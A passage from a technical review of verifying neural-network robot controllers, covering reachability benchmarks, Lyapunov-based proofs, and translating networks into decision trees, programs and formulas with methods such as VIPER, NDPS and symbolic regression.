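| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s, 30 steps | Two tools proved it for ordinary training, in 2 and 7 minutes |
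| Double pendulum | 4 | not stated | 1 s, 20 steps | Two tools proved it, in 67 s and 14 minutes |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 5 s, 50 steps | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 s, 40 steps | No tool proved it for the full starting set |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | 10 s, about 500 steps | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set, in 227 s |

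The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified the quadrotor, which has twelve, in about half a minute. Most tools failed on the cart-pole, even though it has only four. The cart-pole's controller acts about every 0.02 seconds and must bring the pole to rest within eight seconds, then hold it there for another two. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that so many control steps make the enclosures too loose. CORA succeeded only after the researchers cut the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original volume.

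The docking problem has linear dynamics, and simulated runs appear to behave well. Its specification is a speed limit that rises with the distance between the two spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear limit. That may not fully explain them, because CORA's reachable set also grew out of control. JuliaReach, another tool, proved the property in 7.5 seconds once the researchers halved the range of starting velocities.

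Splitting the starting set often makes a proof possible, but it takes a lot of computation. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts, which explains much of the 58 minutes it took. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower.

Training can also make a network easier to verify. In the obstacle task, researchers trained another controller of the same size on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA's verification time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3, and JuliaReach, which had failed on the ordinary controller, proved the new one safe in under 8 seconds. This is a serious alternative to translation, since the engineer never has to fit a symbolic controller to the network.

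A verdict still depends on how the tool models the controller's timing. Given the same network for a single pendulum, three of the tools modeled the controller as holding each action until the next control step, and they proved the specification. The fourth, immrax, modeled the network as reacting continuously, and in that model a simulated run missed its deadline.

Tools for these problems have recently improved more in speed than in the range of problems they can solve. The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, and returning tools solved almost exactly the same ones as before. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. All the controllers had at most a thousand units and five hidden layers.

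### Training a network together with its proof

Unlike reachable sets, which cover a fixed length of time, a Lyapunov or barrier function covers unlimited time. The tool has to check only one step, so errors don't build up. Zhu and colleagues searched for a polynomial function of this kind. Other researchers train a network to serve as the function, often along with the controller. Training reduces violations of the Lyapunov or barrier conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then checks all the states in a chosen region. When it finds a violation, the researchers can add that state to the training data and retrain.

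The network's design can guarantee some of the conditions that the proof requires. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), the structure of the Lyapunov function $V$ guarantees that it is positive away from the goal, so the verifier doesn't have to check this. The method checks the remaining conditions with mixed-integer optimisation, which can represent each ReLU's on-off state as a 0-or-1 variable. It also enlarges the proven region after training without changing the network.

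*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) studies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. dReal, an SMT solver that can handle nonlinear functions, proved that $V$ decreases throughout the chosen region except in a small neighbourhood of the goal, where the decrease is too small for a numerical solver to distinguish from zero. There the method approximates the closed loop by a linear system, whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts (the largest is about −7.5), so the ball settles. Numerical tests suggest that the controller works over a larger region than the proof covers.

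High-dimensional systems remain the main obstacle. The verifier has to cover a whole region instead of following a small set of states through time, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each axis into ten gives 1,000 boxes for the three-variable iron ball, a million for a system with six variables, and a trillion for the twelve-variable quadrotor. Good bounds allow much larger boxes but don't remove this growth. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) leaves high-dimensional systems to future work, as does the 2026 paper on structured Lyapunov functions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports better results than a standard linear controller on a ring of connected systems, but calls high-dimensional verification "an open challenge".

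The VNN-COMP benchmark for Lyapunov stability goes up to six variables, for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the verifier has to handle only one kind of nonlinearity. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would also require a bound on the approximation error.

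### Dividing the task into verified segments

A long task is easier to verify when a few explicit rules divide it into short ones. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did this in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021) for a simulated model of the F1/10, a small self-driving racing car. The car senses the track with a 1,081-beam laser scanner and must not hit a wall. The researchers divided tracks into five kinds of segment (straight, left turn, right turn, sharp left turn and sharp right turn) and trained a separate network for each.

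Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, and the proof has two parts:

- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a set number of steps without hitting a wall.
- Every state in the exit region is a valid entry state for whichever segment comes next.

By induction, the car can safely complete a track of any length made of these segments. The verifier, Verisig, has to analyze the car's motion through only one segment at a time. Verisig also served as a point of comparison in 2023 for controllers written as programs.

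The car also has to work out which segment it is in. If the scanner's range is short, a distant sharp turn can look like a straight. Another network predicts the kind of segment, and the proof accounts for its mistakes by checking the complete controller, including when the controller applies the wrong network. An algorithm, rather than a person, can choose the entry and exit regions. It collects examples from simulated runs of states that lead to a crash and states that the car reaches from other states. It fits boxes to these examples, and Verisig then tries to prove that the boxes work.

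The method requires a task that divides naturally into a few recurring parts. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a robot in a building with an unknown layout could work the same way, one stretch of corridor at a time. Sorting through a pile of unfamiliar objects has no such obvious division. The proof also assumes that the five segment shapes are accurate, and the researchers did not use a physical car.

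### Building networks to match a symbolic model

Sun and Shoukry (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, seek guarantees for tasks the robot was not trained on. They train a library of ReLU networks using only an approximate simulator of the robot. Ordinary training can produce any piecewise linear function, so they add a step that changes each network's weights as little as possible to make it compute a function from a chosen family of such functions. They prove a bound on how much this step can change the network's output.

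The robot receives its task only later, as a workspace layout, a temporal logic formula such as "visit A, then B or C, and never touch D", and an estimate of the simulator's errors. Software then builds a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states and a probability for each move between them. Each network in the library corresponds to a transition in this model. The software analyses the model to decide which networks to use and when, and combines them into a planner without further training.

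The probabilities come from treating the next state as normally distributed around a corrected prediction:

$$s' \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(s, a) + \mu_g(s, a),\; \sigma_g^2(s, a)\big),$$

where $f$ is the approximate simulator, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the mean and variance of its estimated error. The guarantee is therefore about probabilities, and it is only as good as that estimate. The formulas must also be ones that a finite run can settle, so a task like the office robot's endless round of two offices falls outside the method. Unlike most work in this area, the experiments included an actual robotic vehicle.

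The neural networks in both designs still choose the robot's movements, but an explicit structure limits what each network has to do. This makes the proof manageable without reproducing a finished network in another form. However, the engineer has to plan for verification before training, so neither method helps someone who already has a single large network and wants to know whether it is safe.

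### Where translation still helps

For the cruise controller, or the quadrotor over five seconds, verification is no longer a reason to translate. A direct proof covers the network that the robot will run, so a translation error like the one in toy Pong can't undermine it. But the conditions that favour direct proof are fairly specific: known equations, a state that the controller can observe fully, at most about a dozen variables, fewer than a thousand units, a few dozen control steps and a small set of starting states.

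A simpler controller can be easier to verify, as the cart-pole shows. CORA needed 227 seconds to prove that the network balances the pole over ten seconds, from starting ranges of ±0.04 for position and angle and ±0.02 for the two velocities. Bastani and colleagues proved their tree stable in 3.9 seconds, for starting ranges of similar size and over unlimited time. The comparison is rough, because the two carts differ physically and the tree imitated a classical controller. But the tree is linear near upright, so a Lyapunov function could replace the 500-step calculation. The same method would apply to a ReLU network if none of its units switches near upright, because the network is then linear there too. However, that linear region may be tiny, whereas an engineer who extracts a tree can choose how many pieces it has.

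Translation is less useful when the robot or the specification makes verification hard. A degree-four polynomial has 70 coefficients in four variables and 1,820 in twelve, so searching for a polynomial Lyapunov function gets harder as the dimension grows, even for a very simple controller. Replacing the network also leaves the nonlinear speed limit in the docking problem unchanged, although a controller with few linear pieces might keep the reachable sets tighter.

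The case for translation is strongest when a large network does a fairly simple job from a few meaningful inputs. An extraction method that learns only from the network's outputs is not limited by the number of units, and the verifier only has to check the small controller it produces. The robot must then run that controller instead of the original network, because the proof does not cover the network.

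## Translating a controller into a decision tree

Bastani and colleagues made their cart-pole and Pong trees with an algorithm called VIPER, which uses only the network's outputs, not its weights. VIPER lets the tree drive the cart and records the network's output for each state the tree reaches. This provides training data for the states that follow the tree's own mistakes, which a recording of the network driving would lack.

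### How VIPER works

Each round has five steps:

1. The current controller runs in the simulator. In the first round this is the oracle, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. The oracle labels every visited state with the action it would have taken there, and VIPER adds these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. VIPER gives each state a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost.
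4. It draws a new dataset from the old one, picking states with probability proportional to their weights.
5. It fits a new tree to this dataset with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one test at a time.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. For Atari Pong, it used 80 rounds with ten runs in each.

The first two steps and the refitting come from DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The weights are VIPER's addition. They use two quantities that many reinforcement-learning methods already compute. $V(s)$ is the total reward the oracle expects to earn from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. The weight is

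$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the oracle's expected total reward from some state is 100. If the worst action there reduces the total to 0, perhaps because the pole is about to fall, the state's weight is 100, but if it reduces the total only to 99, the weight is 1. One state of weight 100 among a hundred states of weight 1 makes up about half of the resampled data. A small tree has only a few tests, and the weighting makes training use them for states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

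The weight doesn't depend on which mistake the tree makes. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and 0 points, choosing the second loses only 1 point, but VIPER still gives the state a weight of 100. This makes no difference on the cart-pole, because there are only two possible pushes and so only one possible mistake in each state.

Networks trained with policy gradients often have no $Q$-function. For these, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. This is justified for networks trained with a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, but a network trained in another way may assign a very high probability to one action even when the choice hardly matters.

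Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why counting disagreements with the oracle isn't enough to judge a controller. The agent starts in the middle. A prize of $T$ points lies through a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. The oracle goes left and turns in at the door. A controller that always goes left disagrees with the oracle only at the door, but it misses the prize and earns nothing. A controller that always goes right earns nearly $T$ points, even though it disagrees with the oracle almost everywhere. Choosing the controller with higher fidelity, measured as plain agreement, would therefore mean choosing the one that always goes left.

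### What the bound guarantees

The losses from the tree's mistakes are easy to add up if we measure each one against what the oracle would have earned from the same state. Suppose the oracle would earn 100 points from the start, and three of the tree's choices lose 3, 0 and 10 points by this measure. If it makes no other mistakes, the tree earns 87. The sum is exact only over the states that the tree itself visits, which is another reason to let the tree control the robot.

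From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound. Let $J$ be the expected cost of a controller, meaning its expected total reward with the sign reversed, and let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode. Then, with high probability and after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting controllers satisfies

$$J(\text{tree}) \le J(\text{oracle}) + T\varepsilon + \tilde O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average weighted training error per step, and $\tilde O(1)$ is a remainder that grows at most logarithmically. If an episode has 200 steps and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the tree's expected reward is at most 2 points below the oracle's, apart from the remainder. DAgger's own bound multiplies $T\varepsilon$ by the largest loss of reward that a single wrong action can cause. On the cart-pole, one wrong push can lose all later reward, so that bound can grow with $T^2$. VIPER's weights instead include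 this loss in $\varepsilon$, which keeps the bound proportional to $T$ as long as the tree is accurate in the critical states.

The proof doesn't quite apply to decision trees because it assumes a convex loss, and the loss for fitting a tree is not convex. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe VIPER's fitting step as a heuristic.

Even if the proof did apply, it would limit only the average loss. A tree that drops the pole in one episode out of 10,000 loses at most 200 points in that episode, or 0.02 points per episode on average. The bound doesn't distinguish this tree from one that never drops the pole, so anyone who needs proof of a safety property has to verify the finished tree.

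### The experiments

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for five tasks:

| Task | Oracle | Tree size | Reward, tree and oracle | Verified property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Neural network | 769 nodes | 21 and 21 | Robustness at five states |
| Toy Pong | Neural network | 31 nodes | 250 and 250 | Never loses, after repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | Neural network | 3 nodes | 200 and 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps |
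| Cart-pole, balancing | Linear quadratic regulator | 3 nodes, linear leaves | 200 and not stated | Stable near upright |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | Neural network | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 and 4,189 | None |

Atari Pong gives the clearest evidence that VIPER's weights help. DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score of 21, while VIPER needed 769. To score 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER 127. In Pong, the oracle network read the screen's pixels, while the tree read positions and velocities that the researchers had extracted from them.

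Each leaf of the Pong tree covers a box in the state space, so the robustness check only has to find the distance from a given state to the nearest box with a different action. This took under 2.9 seconds per state, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the larger DAgger tree.

For comparison, the researchers ran the Reluplex solver on a neural network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth, even though it only had to find the distance to within 0.1. The tree's answers were accurate to 0.00001. The researchers used a separate network, trained on the same inputs as the tree, because the oracle worked on images. The gap between the tree and the network would probably be smaller with current tools.

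Perfect test scores were weak evidence in two of the tasks. Despite perfect scores, the toy Pong tree could lose and the cart-pole tree let the pole sway.

The half-cheetah tree earned about 4% less reward than its network and needed almost ten thousand nodes to come that close. An ordinary regression tree gives one fixed output per leaf, so it approximates smoothly varying joint commands in steps, which may explain much of its size. The same coarseness appears on the cart-pole in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), where a tree compresses a continuous range of forces into a few levels. The network holds the pole at zero, but with the tree the pole swings within a small range while the force keeps changing sign. The paper measures the largest swing and the rate of these reversals, which would matter on a real cart because constant reversals wear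 out motors.

### Checking extracted trees for longer

The ten-step proof for the cart-pole covered a small part of an episode. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested such trees over 200 steps. They used VIPER to extract 21 trees from cart-pole networks, with leaf limits from 2 to 128, and tried to prove that the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track. They could not prove this for any tree, and for 20 of them they found starting states that lead to a failure.

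Many of those failures are unsurprising, because only three of the trees averaged at least 490 points out of 500 in testing. All three passed the ten-step check, but one failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, a problem that a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss. Another also had confirmed failures. For the third, the researchers found neither a failure nor a proof.

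For some trees, proofs can cover longer periods. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, extracted a five-node cart-pole tree with VIPER and proved that it keeps the pole within a small angle forever. Their verifier computes reachable sets, as the tools for networks do. When the controller chooses its next action, the verifier compares the current set with each test in the tree. If every state falls on the same side of a test, the whole set follows that branch. Otherwise the verifier splits the set in two and follows both parts. Once all the new sets lie inside sets it has already explored, no new states can be reached, so the proof holds for unlimited time. The proof also covers the motion between control steps, when the system could briefly leave the safe region without a step-by-step check detecting it.

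The cuts are the main difficulty. A five-node tree has three leaves, so each control step could split a set into three, and 25 steps could produce $3^{25}$ sets, or about 850 billion. In practice, most sets follow a single branch. Schilling and colleagues found that verification time depends mostly on how often sets straddle a threshold, and that the number of nodes is a poor guide. They also proved that the general problem is undecidable for unlimited time, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, even when the action simply sets the speed at which each state variable changes.

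Trees have a drawback here too. A network usually gives similar actions in similar states, which helps keep a reachable set together. A tree can give opposite actions on either side of a threshold, which splits the set into two parts that move apart.

Schilling and colleagues also compare a tree with the network it imitates, which is rarely done. The network steered a quadrotor with six state variables along a corridor. To verify it in 2019, Ivanov and co-workers had to split the starting set into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. Schilling and colleagues fitted a 177-node tree to 500 of the network's decisions, without VIPER, and verified it for the whole starting set at once. They report the time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Both are far shorter than the time taken to verify the network, but the two teams used different verifiers, and tools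 for networks have improved since 2019.

### Converting a network exactly

A tree that imitates a network can differ from it in some states, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a tree with a path for every pattern of on and off units can reproduce it exactly. The tests in such a tree are oblique, meaning they compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, whereas CART compares a single input. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such trees and ReLU networks are equivalent for networks with one output unit, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves it for every feedforward ReLU network.

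Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, give an algorithm for controllers that choose among a few actions. They illustrate it with a network that has one hidden unit and three actions. The hidden unit computes $\max(0, x_1)$, where $x_1$ is one of the inputs. The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and $\max(0, x_1)$, and the controller picks the action with the highest score. The algorithm first splits on whether the hidden unit is on:

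- If $x_1 \le 0$, the unit is off and the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the controller always picks action 1.
- If $x_1 > 0$, the third score is $x_1$. A second split is then necessary, because action 1 wins up to $x_1 = 0.001$ and action 3 wins beyond it.

The result is a tree with three leaves. For a larger network, the algorithm goes through the hidden units in order. At each one, it solves small linear programs to check whether the unit can be on and whether it can be off in the current region, and it splits the region only if both are possible. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, it compares the scores.

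Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action in every state. A proof about the tree therefore also holds for the network, at least in exact arithmetic, and they suggest verifying the tree while the robot keeps running the network. With VIPER, the robot has to run the tree for the proof to apply. Because the translation is exact, the tree copies every fault of the network, along with any needless complexity. In the example, two of the three leaves choose action 1, and a single test, $x_1 \le 0.001$, would produce the same actions.

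Size is the main limit. A layer of $w$ units divides a space of $n$ inputs into at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{w}{k}$$

regions. For the cart-pole, with four inputs, a layer of eight units gives at most 163. The 64-unit network from the first section has only 450 learned numbers, but it could have up to 679,121 regions. A second layer of the same width can multiply that by the same number again, to about 460 billion. For a quadrotor with twelve inputs, one layer of 64 units already allows about four trillion.

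Chang and colleagues stress that the number of nodes grows only polynomially with layer width, whereas earlier methods had exponential worst cases. This holds for a fixed number of inputs and layers, but the exponent is roughly the product of the two. These are upper limits, and actual trees can be much smaller. Still, the network is often more compact than the tree. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that $M$ units can represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the branches share the same weights.

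Chang and colleagues converted each of their networks in under a minute. Verification was then up to 21 times faster on mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, but at most twice as fast on the cart-pole. The solver is faster because it no longer needs a variable for each hidden unit at every step. But the feedback loop remains as hard to handle as before. When given all the steps of a cart-pole run at once, the solver couldn't finish within 60,000 seconds for more than ten steps, with either form of controller. The researchers used their own solver throughout and left a fuller comparison with the leading verification tools to future work.

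### Trees trained without an oracle

Imitation made sense in 2018 because nobody had a good way to train a tree by trial and error. Bastani and colleagues tried fitted Q-iteration, which refits the tree at every training step, but after 200,000 practice runs on the cart-pole, the tree's reward was only 104.3 out of 200.

Gradient methods can't easily train a decision tree because a small change to a threshold usually doesn't change any of the recorded actions. SYMPOL, which Marton and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this problem by treating the tree's yes-or-no decisions as gradual when it computes how to adjust the thresholds. The tree still makes hard decisions when it acts. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, can then train the tree directly, without a finished controller for it to imitate. PPO also trains a separate model that estimates future reward.

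König and colleagues trained SYMPOL trees with up to seven tests on a path. The cart-pole trees they used as a starting point averaged 496 points out of 500, so this task no longer requires an oracle. The researchers also tried to verify three high-scoring SYMPOL trees and the three good VIPER trees, but could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps. For one of the six, the proof covered only 27 steps.

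Their method, VESPA, uses the failed proofs to retrain the tree. The verifier divides the reachable states into boxes and follows them until one contains an unsafe state. The program then traces that box back ten steps, to states from which the pole might still be kept from falling. Half of the new training episodes start there, and the other half start from the usual states so that the tree keeps working on them. The verifier then runs again. VESPA automates this kind of repair, which Bastani and colleagues had done by hand on their Pong tree.

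On mountain car, none of the original trees was safe, but VESPA produced a tree that was proven safe in 53 of 60 runs. More training without the counterexamples did so in 46. On the cart-pole, VESPA raised the average proof length from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, and more training without the counterexamples raised it to at least 85.2. No cart-pole proof reached 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the training episodes ended at step 200 and the tests ran to step 500.

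Some methods use neither an oracle nor trial and error. *dtControl* (2020) converts a controller that another program has constructed and proved correct, typically a huge table of states and actions, into a much smaller tree. The tree reproduces the table exactly, so the proof also applies to the tree. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) uses a model of the decision problem to search directly for a small tree. But as Schilling and colleagues point out, it is generally unclear how to construct a controller that is safe from the outset when the dynamics are nonlinear, as they are for most robots.

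An oracle is therefore optional for small tasks, but it is useful when an engineer already has a network that works well and wants a tree that behaves like it. The oracle can also have inputs that the tree lacks, like the pixels in Pong, or it can be a classical controller with a property worth copying, like the regulator on the cart-pole. Researchers still extract trees from networks for such reasons. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has 50 inputs and about 1,800 tests at a maximum depth of 15, or about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20. The paper fits these trees to 100,000 recorded decisions and measures fidelity as how often the tree and the network agree, so a disagreement that causes a crash counts no more than a harmless one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*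 (2026) also starts with a neural teacher, then prunes the tree to try to make it easier to read.

Cart-pole has four state variables and mountain car has two, so success on them doesn't show that direct training would work for a walking robot. The main experiments with both approaches also don't show how well a tree works on real hardware, because Bastani, Schilling, Chang, König and their colleagues all tested their trees in simulation.

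## Translating a controller into a formula or program

Formulas and programs suit continuous commands, which the half-cheetah tree could only approximate in steps. A formula such as $a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$ gives a slightly different action for every state and fits on one line. A program can switch between several formulas and use recent sensor readings as well as the current one. However, the search is harder, because a small change to a program's structure can change the robot's behaviour completely, which makes it difficult to improve a bad program gradually.

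### A program that drives a car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a trained network to guide the search for a program, a method they call Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). Their task was to drive a simulated racing car in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) by setting the steering and acceleration from 29 sensor readings.

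The first step is to restrict which programs the search may consider. The domain-specific language allows arithmetic on sensor readings and has two operations for using past readings: `peek` selects one, and `fold` combines several, here the last five. A grammar called a sketch then limits the programs to a form an engineer would expect, PID controllers with "if" statements that switch between them. A PID controller calculates the error, which is the difference between a sensor reading and its target. It multiplies the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in error each by its own constant, then adds the results. The search chooses the sensors, the constants and the conditions for switching.

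One of the acceleration programs it found is, in ordinary notation,

$$a_t = 3.97\,(c - r_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(c - r_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t),$$

where $r$ is the engine speed and the target $c$ is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for a fixed engine speed, slightly higher when the car is almost exactly centred, and eases off when the engine speed is rising quickly.

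To find such a program, NDPS first records a lap driven by the network, which serves as the oracle. It then looks for a program $e$ that minimises the distance to the oracle $e_N$ over the set $H$ of recorded sensor histories:

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \| e(h) - e_N(h) \|.$$

At each round, NDPS lists program templates that resemble the current best one, shorter ones first, and chooses their constants with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good values when each trial takes a lot of computation. It then lets the best program drive and adds the readings from that lap to $H$, as VIPER does with its trees. The search stops when the reward no longer improves. Distance is easier to work with than reward because it can be measured between the program's output and the network's at every recorded reading, whereas reward depends on the whole lap. Unlike VIPER's weighting, however, this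 sum counts a difference on a straight road as much as the same difference in a sharp bend.

The network was faster than the program on both training tracks, and the program needed almost every part of the method:

| Controller | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.3 s | 109.7 s |
| NDPS program | 61.6 s | 158.9 s |
| NDPS without "if" statements | 61.6 s | 165.1 s |
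| Search without the network | 127.1 s | No program finished |
| Search without readings from the program's own laps | No program finished | No program finished |
| Search without the sketch | No program finished | No program finished |

The failures occurred even though each search could run for up to twelve hours. The "if" statements barely helped on the easier track. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up whose method keeps the network close to what a program can express, reports that TORCS isn't deterministic even with a fixed random seed, so very small differences in lap time mean little.

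The program's steering also varied much less than the network's, and the program handled sensor failures better. When each of its two essential sensors failed half the time on CG-Speedway-1, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21. On four tracks not used in training, the programs finished and the networks crashed every time. Verma and colleagues suggest that the sketch helps by ruling out the more erratic controllers.

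In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected a simpler cause, which was that the programs drove more slowly and a slow car is more likely to get round an unfamiliar bend. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed. Only 13 of 30 training runs produced a network that could complete the first track, and only four of 15 produced one that could complete Aalborg, but most of the successful networks also completed the unseen tracks. Of the networks trained on the first track, 76% completed one of its two paired test tracks and 69% completed the other. All four Aalborg networks completed both of theirs, and they averaged 144 seconds on Aalborg, faster than the program. The programs' advantage on new tracks therefore came at least partly from how the network had been trained, and it is weak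 evidence for programs as such.

Verma and colleagues also proved two kinds of property of the program. If the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. For any sensor readings in the normal range, the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03. They admit this bound isn't very useful, because the simulator clips commands to a much narrower range. Both proofs rely only on the program and include no model of the car, so they don't establish that the car stays on the track.

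### Fitting a formula to a network

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data, without fixing its form in advance. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) used it to translate networks that control a pendulum into formulas. A motor at the pivot has to swing the pendulum up and hold it there. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the controller has to build up the swing first.

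Cyranka and colleagues trained a deep network by reinforcement learning, sampled the states it had encountered in training, and recorded its action in each. They then used an evolutionary search to find formulas that predicted those actions. The search starts with a population of formulas, repeatedly changes them at random (for example, by replacing a plus with a times or altering a constant), and keeps those that fit well for their size. The user limits the number of operators, and the search returns the best formula it has found at each size. Cyranka and colleagues allowed only basic arithmetic. Adding functions such as tanh made the formulas longer without improving their scores much.

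The formula produced by regression alone fit the network's actions well but scored −1,061 on average, compared with −149 for the network, where 0 is perfect. Its constants were therefore tuned in simulation to maximise reward, using either gradients or CMA-ES, an evolutionary method for numerical optimisation. CMA-ES raised the score to −165. The tuned formula is only loosely a translation of the network, because tuning rewards good behaviour whether or not it matches the network's.

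The tuned formula simplifies to

$$a = -(8.39\sin\theta + 2.09\,\omega)\cos\theta + 0.24\sin\theta,$$

and it is possible to work out what it does. Near the top, $\cos\theta$ is close to 1, so the motor pushes against both the lean and the motion. Near the bottom, $\cos\theta$ is close to −1, which reverses the sign of the velocity term. The motor then pushes in the direction of motion and builds up the swing, much as a child does on a playground swing.

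*Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) starts from a set of outputs, such as unsafe actions, and uses interpolants to derive a compact symbolic description of the inputs that lead to them. If two statements contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement that follows from one, contradicts the other, and uses only the variables they share. In a network layer, the shared variables can be the layer's inputs, so the interpolant is a condition on those inputs alone. Working backwards through the layers gives a condition on what the robot senses.

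The exact set of inputs is usually too complicated to compute, so the method approximates it from outside and inside. For the robot on a line with $u = -0.6x$, the inputs that make $u$ greater than 0.3 are those with $x < -0.5$. The condition $x < -0.4$ is an outer approximation, and $x < -0.6$ is an inner one. The controller never gives such a command if the robot can never enter the outer set, and it certainly gives one whenever the robot is in the inner set. Dathathri and colleagues also used the method to extract simple control laws. The description is of the network itself, so an engineer can use it while leaving the network in control, but it covers only the controller's outputs, not the closed loop.

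### Pendulums that never reach the top

Cyranka and colleagues built their formulas to test a common assumption, that a simple controller with a good average score is safer to put on a machine than a deep network. They began with a formula that Landajuela and co-workers had found in 2021 by an earlier symbolic policy search:

$$a = -7.08\sin\theta - \frac{13.39\sin\theta + 3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta} + 0.27.$$

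They tested it in the simulator used for training and in one that differed only in how it computed each step. The training simulator uses a semi-implicit Euler scheme, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the angle. The other uses explicit Euler, which updates the angle with the old velocity. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the average scores were as follows:

| Controller | Semi-implicit (training) | Explicit |
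|---|---|---|
| Earlier formula | −150 | −703 |
| New formula, tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | −659 |
| New formula, tuned by gradients | −207 | −604 |
| Network with ten hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The earlier formula performs as well as the deep network in training conditions. With the other scheme, the formula's score drops sharply, while the network's barely changes. The new formulas contain no division by $\cos\theta$, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

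Scores at different step sizes aren't comparable, because each step adds a penalty and a smaller step means more penalties. At a step of 0.025 seconds, the earlier formula scored −318 and the network −298 in the semi-implicit simulator. In the explicit simulator, the formula scored −994 and the network −278. So on average, halving the step did little harm to the formula by itself, and most of the damage came from switching from the semi-implicit to the explicit scheme.

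Explicit Euler is physically inaccurate at a step of 0.05 seconds. It adds about 4% to the energy of a small swing around the bottom at every step, so the energy of an uncontrolled pendulum doubles roughly every second, which doesn't happen in a real pendulum. But both schemes approach the true motion as the step shrinks, and Cyranka and colleagues proved that the earlier formula fails there too.

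They looked for failures with an evolutionary search over starting states, which kept the states that led to the worst scores. Some of the resulting runs seemed to repeat forever without reaching the top. A simulation can't establish that, because rounding errors might create a loop that doesn't exist or hide a slow drift towards the goal. A proof has to show that an exact loop exists. If the loop has $m$ steps and $g$ is the simulator's rule for one step, its states satisfy

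$$x_1 = g(x_0), \quad x_2 = g(x_1), \quad \dots, \quad x_0 = g(x_{m-1}),$$

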